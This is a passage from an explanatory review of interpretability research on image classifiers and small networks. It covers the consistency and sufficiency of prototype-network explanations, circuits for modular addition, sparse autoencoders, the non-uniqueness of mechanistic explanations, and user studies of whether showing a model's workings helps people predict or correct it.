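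The newer designs are clearly better than ProtoPNet, but the claim by Nauta and colleagues that PIP-Net "closes" the gap is too strong for a consistency of about 50. Accuracy is a poor guide to consistency and stability. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between axes and the rule that keeps only the highest value, OPAL's accuracy fell by just 0.6 percentage points, while its consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and its stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

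Schlinge and colleagues, who had designed none of the networks they tested, reported less favourable results. They used their own version of the consistency score, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those in the table. ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net all scored low, though PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the other two. A prototype often seemed to stand for one thing in a single photograph but stood for several across the test set. They also found that Chen and colleagues' method for removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes deleted only about 108 of the 2,000 and left about as much background in the matches as before.

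Part of the disagreement comes from which matches people look at. Schlinge and colleagues report that the original evaluation of PIP-Net considered only the ten training images nearest to each prototype, and that agreement with bird parts was notably lower on the whole test set. Chen and colleagues also relied on the nearest patches when they defended ProtoPNet. The best matches may all show crests even if the hundredth shows a branch. However, the networks Schlinge and colleagues trained were less accurate than the originals, by 8% in PIP-Net's case, and their PIP-Net used a 7 × 7 grid instead of the original 28 × 28. A coarser grid makes it harder for a prototype to match only one small part, so the test may have been unfair to PIP-Net.

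None of these methods requires people to mark the parts of birds before training. PIP-Net and OPAL learn from class labels alone, though PIP-Net also relies on its designers' judgment of which alterations people would regard as leaving the picture the same. LucidPPN, which has the highest consistency, depends on outlines of bird parts generated by a separate model. Checking consistency, however, does require parts marked by people. Of the five image collections that Carretero and colleagues used, only the birds came with marked parts, so these scores don't show whether OPAL's prototypes for cars or flowers are equally consistent.

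Even a perfect consistency score would not show that distances track likeness. In the compression experiment, a prototype could have matched the bird's head every time and still got its high score from the JPEG patterns. Better evidence would come from pairs of photographs that differ in one known respect. Editing a cardinal's crest to make it brown should greatly increase its distance from a red-crest prototype, while compressing the photograph or removing the feeder should hardly change the distance. If a network passed this test for nearly all its prototypes, on matches chosen at random instead of the ten best, users would have good reason to believe that its distances track the likeness they see. The ProtoPNets trained on compressed photographs fail the test. PIP-Net has passed roughly half of it, since Schlinge and colleagues found that its matches changed least when they slightly altered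 the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of photographs all at once.

### Two penguins with one explanation

Even if a network's matches always look right to people, the few that it shows may not be enough to determine the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an invented classifier that distinguishes two species of penguin using five prototypes. The prototypes are named here only to make the example easier to follow, and those in a real network would have no names.

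| Prototype | Score, photograph A | Score, photograph B | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

As in ProtoPNet, the classifier multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each species. For photograph A, the totals are

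- emperor: 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47;
- royal: 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115.

The label is "royal penguin". If the software shows only the strongest match, the explanation is that the photograph contains a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. This explanation seems reasonable.

Photograph B has the same strongest match with the same score, so its explanation would be identical. But its total is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 for the emperor and still 115 for the royal, so the label is "emperor penguin". The royal beak counted in favour of "royal" in both photographs but did not determine the label by itself in either.

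An explanation is *sufficient* if every input that fits it receives the same label. To find a sufficient explanation for photograph A, one can list the scores from highest to lowest and stop as soon as no possible values of the remaining scores could change the label. Each remaining score can be anywhere from zero to the last score listed. If only the royal beak is listed, the other four scores could be as high as 8, and photograph B shows what may happen then.

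The next score to add is 3, for the emperor's neck patch. No unlisted score can exceed 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crests score 0. The totals are then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 for the emperor and 15 + 80 + 0 = 95 for the royal, so the label stays "royal" whatever the unlisted scores are. A sufficient explanation is therefore "the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3, and nothing else scores more than 3". The added score is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak that evidence was. A list of points in the winner's favour would leave this out.

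### How many comparisons are enough

Soria and colleagues applied this method to ProtoPNets trained on real images. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation for four of the image collections they used.

| Images | All | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
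| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Showing the ten best matches would be enough to settle the decision for a typical digit but not for a typical bird. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations were misleading for the networks they trained, because other images could fit the same explanation but get a different label.

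A likely reason is that hundreds of matches, even if each is weak, can together outweigh the few that the user sees. Schlinge and colleagues found that, on average, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score for the same bird photograph. For PIP-Net, the average was 68, so its sufficient explanations may well be shorter, though someone would have to calculate them to be sure.

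A more ingenious method uses the distances between the prototypes. By the triangle inequality, no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, so two known distances limit the third. In the bird classifier at the start, the first cardinal is at (3, 3) and the tanager at (6, 8), so they are √34, or about 5.83, apart. A photograph at distance 1 from the first cardinal must therefore be at least 4.83 from the tanager. The other cardinal has the same label as the first, so the photograph's distance from the first cardinal is enough to guarantee "cardinal".

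A second distance narrows the limits. The photograph is at distance 1 from one cardinal and 2 from the other, so it lies on a circle around each. The circles cross within 0.89 of the point (2.6, 3.2), so the photograph must be at least 4.99 from the tanager. Soria and colleagues use the same geometry in many dimensions, with spheres instead of circles. Their program adds distances between patches and prototypes until the label is certain, then removes every distance that isn't needed to keep it certain.

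For birds that ProtoPNet labelled correctly, explanations based on the triangle inequality needed 671 patch–prototype pairs on average. For wrongly labelled birds, they needed all 98,000 distances the network had computed, so they did not shorten the record. These figures come from only five photographs per species, and calculations with spheres on the larger images ran past a two-day limit. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a sign that the label is wrong. That seems sensible, because when two species have nearly equal scores, it takes more distances to rule one of them out.

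The explanations may be longer than they need to be. The check allows for every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. When the list has 239 prototypes, for example, the check still allows for all the remaining ones that favour a rival species to score as high as they can at once. A real photograph that matched so many unrelated birds would be very unusual. A defender of ProtoPNet could therefore ask for a weaker guarantee, such as that 99 in 100 real photographs with the same ten best matches get the same label. This would probably need fewer prototypes, but the guarantee would depend on the photographs people happen to take and could fail for those from a new camera or website.

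A different design could also make short explanations sufficient. OPAL's anchors are all √2 (about 1.41) apart. If a photograph lies less than half that distance from one anchor, the triangle inequality guarantees that every other anchor is further away. That one distance would then be enough to determine the label among all 200 species, whatever the photograph's other coordinates were.

### The encoder again

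A sufficient set of distances guarantees the label for any photograph that has those distances. The encoder determines which photographs have them. Soria and colleagues define their explanations as conditions on the encoder's output, so the explanations don't identify those photographs.

For example, the plumage and feeder encoders both place the new photograph at distance 1 from the first cardinal, so the same guarantee holds in both classifiers. Removing the feeder changes that distance in the feeder classifier, so the guarantee is still true of that classifier but no longer applies to the photograph.

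Researchers can also look for sufficient sets of pixels. A set is sufficient if every picture containing those exact pixels gets the same label, so this approach takes the encoder into account. For the feeder classifier, the set would have to include much of the feeder and might leave out the bird, and the user would learn a great deal from that. But proving that a set is sufficient can take too much computing to be practical for a large network, and Soria and colleagues doubt that people can interpret scattered pixels. Their own method avoids this heavy computation because it starts after the encoder.

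For the last step of a particular network, whether the comparisons determine the label is a mathematical question, and one pair of real photographs like the two penguins is enough to show that an explanation is insufficient. To show that a design succeeds, its builders would have to prove that about ten comparisons guarantee the label for nearly every photograph, including those the network gets wrong. To extend the result to the whole classifier, they would also have to show that the distances stay within the guaranteed limits however the rest of the picture changes, as long as the visible parts in the boxes stay the same.

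## Whether learned features can be identified

Two of the earlier views depend on people finding out what a network's features are. If opaque features leave a decision unexplained, someone has to make them less opaque to explain it. An engineer also usually has to know what the numbers in a trace stand for before shortening it. Researchers have identified almost all the features of one small classifier, but it is much less clear that anyone can do this for a bird classifier.

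### Adding on a circle

On a clock face, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on sums of this kind, with 113 in place of 12. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and chooses one of 113 answers, so it is a classifier.

The end of its trace looks as unhelpful as the bird classifier's. The last hidden layer has 512 units, and the network in effect scores each of the 113 answers by multiplying the units' outputs by 512 weights and adding the products. That takes 57,856 multiplications in total, and they look nothing like adding two numbers.

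Nanda and colleagues discovered that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle. On a clock with 12 hours, w would be 30°. The number 8 would be at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 would be at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The middle of the network combines the two positions in the way that two identities from school trigonometry describe:

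cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 8 and 6 these give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of the number 2.

The weights for each possible answer c contain that answer's own position, cos(wc) and sin(wc). Multiplying the two positions entry by entry and adding the products gives the score:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

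A cosine is highest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when c is the right answer. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1, so the network uses five circles. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart on the others. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn. On the other four it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all the circles counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

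Under the same assumption, the network's last step is a comparison with prototypes. Each answer has a stored point with ten coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The answer with the highest score has the nearest point, because the squared distance is 10 minus twice the score. A comparison account would list 113 distances, but a reader would need to know about the circles to learn much from the list.

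Nanda and colleagues checked this description in several ways. Ten directions, two for each circle, reproduced the table of 57,856 weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the real scores with that sum reduced the network's error on the task by about 80%, so most of what the description left out seems to have been noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly worsened the network's performance, while removing all the others improved it. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

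Knowing the features also let the researchers follow the network's training. The network quickly memorized its training examples, which were 30% of the possible pairs, but did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it improved suddenly. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the network had been building the circular mechanism since about the 1,400th pass, which a record of it computing a single sum would not have shown.

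The researchers had two advantages over someone studying a bird classifier. Their network was tiny, and mathematicians already had names for everything in it, while no comparable reference exists for plumage. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Two ways to add

Other networks do the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 instead of 113. A standard transformer learned the method described above, which they call the Clock. A similar network, whose attention they had fixed so that it could not respond to the input, also put the numbers on circles but used the circles differently. They call this second method the Pizza.

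A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is in the direction of 210° and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, so both lie on the same straight line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and each other answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9 but a different sum.

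The Pizza network's score for an answer is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were in the Pizza network, but not in the Clock network. The Pizza network compensates for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with its three main circles.

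Zhong and colleagues also tested both formulas on the Pizza network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The Clock formula, which misdescribes how this network works, still accounted for 75%. An engineer who had considered only the Clock formula might easily have concluded from that figure that it was roughly right.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that Clock and Pizza networks, despite their differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one. Circles have also turned up in an image generator that learned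 modular addition from pictures, where *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometry.

Whether the two networks "do the same thing" depends on the level of detail. They share their features and the outline of their calculation, but differ in the step that follows the features. Someone who only wants to know why the answer was 2 can ignore this difference, but it matters for predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

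### Looking for features without a formula

Nobody can guess a formula for a bird classifier in advance. Some of its units might have obvious meanings anyway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a study from 2020 in which Olah and other researchers examined an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found that it had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies on the way to recognizing cars. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and a feature may be a direction in representation space that belongs to no single unit. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the first one's activity:

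1. They run many photographs through the classifier and record the outputs of one layer.
2. The autoencoder multiplies each recorded list by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The new list is usually much longer than the old one, with one entry for each candidate feature.
3. A penalty in training, or a rule that keeps only the few largest entries, makes nearly all the entries zero for any one photograph.
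4. Each remaining entry multiplies a fixed direction that belongs to its feature, and the autoencoder adds up the results.
5. Training adjusts the weights and directions until this sum comes close to the original list.

Suppose that an autoencoder for the bird classifier has three candidate features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and can use only one at a time. The photograph at (3, 4) is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so the third feature gets the value 5. For the tanager at (6, 8), it gets 10. Without the limit, the autoencoder could also describe the photograph as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second. Both descriptions give the same coordinates, so the sparseness requirement is the only reason to prefer the third feature.

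Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed, perhaps without realizing it, that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. The autoencoder will return a list of features even if the classifier's features don't fit these assumptions. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that people find features separated in this way easier to interpret, which is some evidence that the assumptions are useful.

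Learned features have no names, so engineers usually name each one by looking at the pictures that activate it most. In the feeder encoder, the third feature is strongest when there is no feeder, as in the photograph of the tanager in the forest. If the top ten pictures all show tanagers in forests, an engineer will probably call the feature "scarlet bird with black wings", even though "no feeder" would be correct. The ten strongest pictures are a poor sample here for the same reason that the ten best matches were a poor guide to a prototype.

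A feature's name is more credible if it passes tests. Researchers can ask people who know only the name to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new photographs, including ones chosen to reveal whether the name is wrong, such as a cardinal in the same forest. They can also check whether the network uses the feature, as Harding suggests, by changing the feature's value inside the network and seeing whether the label changes as the name implies.

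### What stays in the error term

The autoencoder rarely reproduces a list exactly. A photograph at (5.2, 5) is closest to the third direction, with the value 7.12, so the autoencoder returns (4.27, 5.70). The difference, (0.93, −0.70), is its error, and the squared length of this error is only 2.6% of the original's.

That 2.6% of the activity determines the label. The point (5.2, 5) is 2.97 from the first cardinal and 3.10 from the tanager, so the classifier labels it "cardinal". The reconstructed point is 2.98 from the cardinal and 2.88 from the tanager. Someone who explained the photograph by the named feature alone would therefore wrongly predict "tanager", despite accounting for more than 97% of the activity.

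*Attribution graphs*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 for its language models, show this kind of remainder. The method is relevant to classifiers because choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary is classification with a very large number of classes. Engineers replace parts of the network with learned features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final choice. The graph includes whatever the features fail to reproduce as an error term. With the error terms included, the sums are correct for the prompt being studied.

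The bird example illustrates what such a graph contains. The classifier ranks the first cardinal above the tanager whenever 41 − 3x − 5y is above zero, and for this photograph the result is 0.4. The named feature and the constant 41 together contribute −0.3, and the error term contributes 0.7. An accurate explanation would therefore be that the only named feature counted toward "tanager", but something unidentified outweighed it.

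The explanation stops at an error term, because the term has no name and the graph doesn't trace where it came from. That is better than being wrong without knowing it. But the share of activity left in error terms doesn't reliably measure how much of the decision they leave unexplained. In the modular-addition network, the five cosines missed 5% of the variation, and the network did better when that 5% was removed. Here a smaller share reversed the answer. Each decision therefore has to be checked for whether the leftover part could have changed the label.

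### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even when an explanation has no error, other explanations may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to count the possible explanations.

Their first network has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build this function from simpler ones in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1" and accept either.

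Researchers commonly begin by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same outputs when they switch off everything else. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. When they interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logical operation on the units before it, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's variables when they intervened on them. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 matching places in total.

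A single unit can have two meanings, depending on which values count as "on". If a unit outputs the sum of two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit can be read as detecting "at least one" if both 1 and 2 count as "on", or "both" if only 2 does.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, probably because it had less spare capacity, but only up to four functions. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained an image classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behavior of its last few layers.

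One cause of such ties is duplication, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. Put in terms of the birds, two units each detect a feeder, and the classifier answers "cardinal" if either is active. A circuit with only the first unit gets every photograph right, and so does an equally simple circuit with only the second. An engineer can break the tie by forcing the second unit on in a photograph without a feeder. The classifier then answers "cardinal", while the circuit that lacks the second unit still answers "tanager". The same test on the first unit rules out the other circuit, leaving only the true account, in which both units matter.

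Some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted might disappear under stricter tests like this. They also describe their networks as toys. Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in larger networks, although researchers dispute how serious it is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a network can contain several circuits with little overlap that all account for the same behaviour. A large network has so many components that different selections of them add up to nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total won't change a decision that has some margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in language models of three families, alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, the opposite of what one might expect from the argument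 about margins.

Two other papers disagree about whether the differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input examples produced circuits with different parts, but the circuits were interchangeable. This suggests that the search method picks at random from a set of equivalent circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the circuits changed with defensible choices of method and were not interchangeable. Both findings may be right, since the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the analysis. Either way, a single published circuit is weak evidence about where in a network a computation happens. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even using other examples of the same concept can change the result substantially, and proposes a method that guarantees some stability.

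Each run of the classifier has one full trace, and it is exact, so the trace doesn't have this problem. Competing descriptions arise only when people try to summarize it.

### When any mapping is allowed

Causal abstraction tests whether intervening on a network has the same effect as the matching intervention on a simple algorithm. The test needs a map from the network's states to the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map is unrestricted, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, which makes the test worthless.

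The proof needs several assumptions, of which two are most important. One is that no layer loses information about the input, so each input produces its own pattern of activity. The other is that every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. The map can then behave like an enormous lookup table. Suppose that no two photographs landed on the same point in the feeder encoder's space. A table could list, for every point, how red the bird in its photograph was and where to move the point to get the label that a plumage-based algorithm would give. With that table, an engineer would "find" plumage in an encoder that responds only to feeders, even though all the knowledge of plumage would be in the table.

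Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave language models unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched the models almost perfectly under intervention, even when the models were untrained and had random weights, or were small trained models that could not do the task.

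However, the agreement broke down when the test sentences used names that had not appeared while the map was being fitted. Maps limited to rotations and similar linear operations behaved far better. Their success rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, though it sometimes exceeded that ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as a point in favour of linear features, but admit that they can't justify this view formally. An engineer who allows only linear maps may miss features that the network stores in some other way, but allowing every map would let the engineer find any feature they looked for.

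Geiger and colleagues think the choice of maps should follow from what people want a computational explanation to do, including the role they give representations. They also point out that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do store information that way. If that remains true, allowing only linear maps loses little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that several maps will usually fit, and limits which ones count.

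Restricting the map to a linear one removes the worst cases, but a linear map can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that link causally unrelated features, which together behave like the variable the researcher hoped to find. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching behavior under intervention doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

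### One underlying explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its *ur-explanation*. This would be the right answer underlying all these candidates. They adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science. If electrons didn't exist and physics were far from the truth, its successful predictions would be a miracle, so it is reasonable to believe that physics is roughly true.

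Two arguments rely on predictive success. The first is that networks predict new data very successfully, so their internal representations probably correspond to real things. The second is that if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activity in every layer, and that activity meets Harding's criteria for representation, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. The proposed example is the work on modular addition.

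The first step is doubtful for a bird classifier. The feeder encoder could do very well on garden photographs without representing anything about birds, and where people had put the feeders would be enough to explain its success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that the encoder still represents something real, because it represents feeders.

The second step has a bigger difficulty, because success is evidence of truth only if false explanations seldom succeed. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations that succeeded perfectly, and Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect agreement from networks that had learned nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than those tests did, since a circuit can give the right outputs without matching the activity in every layer. Their standard would rule out many rival explanations. But even if their argument works, it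 supports only the claim that a good explanation is near the truth. They assert that there is only one such truth without arguing for it separately.

An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Few people conclude from this that mechanics explains nothing. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want explanations for prediction or control could accept several, while those who want a single explanation will need stricter standards.

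### What would settle it

A disagreement between explanations matters to a user when they lead to different predictions about some photograph. For example, a photograph of a cardinal in front of a fence post could show whether the classifier detects feeders or any upright object. If two teams name different units but agree about every photograph and every change to it, the user loses nothing by believing either team. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier might lose something, because switching off the wrong copy of a duplicated unit would have no effect. The engineer therefore also needs to intervene on single units.

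Researchers could make a claim about a feature much more convincing by deciding beforehand which maps to allow, then fitting the map on some photographs and testing it on others with new species and backgrounds. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds a red-plumage feature there too, the feature came from the search rather than from training. The claim would also be more convincing if separate teams using different methods found features that predict the same things.

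The modular-addition network comes close to meeting these demands. Researchers could predict from the circles what would happen when they removed one frequency or all the others, and the network worked without the activity that the circles did not describe. A bird classifier could in principle meet the demands too, one decision at a time, if its engineers had features whose names remained accurate on photographs chosen to prove them wrong, and an error term too small to have changed the label.

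## Whether people predict or correct classifiers better when shown the steps

Engineers could identify every feature that mattered to a decision and still present them in a way that helped nobody. Researchers test what helps by showing people part of a model's workings and measuring how well they then perform a task, often predicting the model's output for new inputs.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

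*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) defends this test by arguing that people find a simple linear model easy to interpret because they can picture how it works and use that picture to predict what it will do with any input. Many psychologists also think that explanations help people learn rules they can apply to new cases. For example, someone who understands that the feeder classifier responds to feeders will predict "tanager" for a cardinal photographed in a forest, while someone who thinks it compares birds will wrongly predict "cardinal".

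The test has several weaknesses. A person can predict a classifier's labels correctly while holding a false belief about how it works. If every test photograph showed either a cardinal at a feeder or a tanager in a forest, someone who thought the feeder classifier used plumage would predict every label. A person can also predict correctly by knowing about birds. If a classifier labels about 90% of photographs correctly, an expert birdwatcher can predict about 90% of its labels just by naming the birds.

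The explanation may also reveal the classifier's answer. A heatmap marks the regions of an image that mattered most to the classifier, but Colin and colleagues imagine one that encodes only the classifier's label. People could use it to predict the label every time without learning anything about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues therefore take explanations away before the test.

Predicting a classifier's answer is also different from correcting it. A person may correctly predict that the classifier will answer "tanager" without realizing that the bird is a cardinal.

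### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest early studies, reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model was a linear formula, far simpler than a neural network, that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed numbers and added the results.

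In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from what people saw. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed the model's price for each of twelve new ones, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

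People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's prices better than the other groups (p < 0.001). People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, although they could have calculated the model's price from the numbers on their screens. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back over the results, but the second experiment showed the same pattern. They suspect participants had too much information to take in.

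People who saw the simple formula did not follow the model more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5). On average, participants would have made better estimates by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so their predicted price was much too high. People who could see a model's formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

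The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave very similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out unusual apartments, and among them the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. The formula had apparently distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms.

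These were favourable conditions for showing people a calculation, because the formula was short and its features had everyday names. The results therefore can't show how people cope with opaque features, but they suggest that some of the difficulty would remain even if engineers could name every coordinate in the bird classifier.

### When heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict the labels given by real neural classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people, about 720 of whom passed their checks for cooperation. Each person saw five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images, and did this three times. One group saw only the images and labels. Six other groups also saw heatmaps with the labeled images, and each group's heatmaps were made by a different method. An eighth group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of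 the image regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds, calculated from the published scores. Guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
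| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A heatmap that marks the snow shows this quickly, and the best method raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. It raised accuracy by about 10 points for the leaves, which people could not tell apart by shape. None of the methods helped with the foxes, which the classifier often confused.

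Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed there because they show where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, a user still does not know whether the classifier responds to pointed tips or to a broad base. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the regions marked in the two classes looked more alike, as one would expect if people need to know what a feature is as well as where it appears. But the study had only three pairs of classes, so something else about the foxes could explain the failure.

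They also compared helpfulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how far the classifier's score falls when researchers remove the pixels the heatmap marks as most important. More faithful heatmaps were, if anything, slightly less helpful, which suggests that a faithful account can be of little use to the people who see it.

### Judging prototypes by eye

Unlike heatmaps, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare an image with examples, called prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) report what they believe were the first experiments with people on these two models. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, including some studies on heatmaps. The prototype studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

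In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its matching patches and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73% of correct predictions and 54% of wrong ones with ProtoPNet, and 66% and 63% with ProtoTree.

At the rates that Kim and colleagues found, the explanations would be of little help in practice. Suppose ProtoPNet labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. A user would accept about 59 of the 80 right labels and reject about 9 of the 20 wrong ones, and so judge about 68 labels correctly. A user who accepted every label without looking at the explanations would judge 80 correctly.

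In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own answer was right, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues did not run this task on the prototype networks' mistakes, but they did run it on mistakes for both kinds of heatmap in their bird studies. With one kind, participants' accuracy fell from 71% when the network was right to 26% when it was wrong. With the other, it fell from 46% to 32%.

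People's ratings of how alike two patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and no statistically significant relation to ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had already found that distances in such networks can fail to match how alike patches look, and these ratings add evidence from ordinary users.

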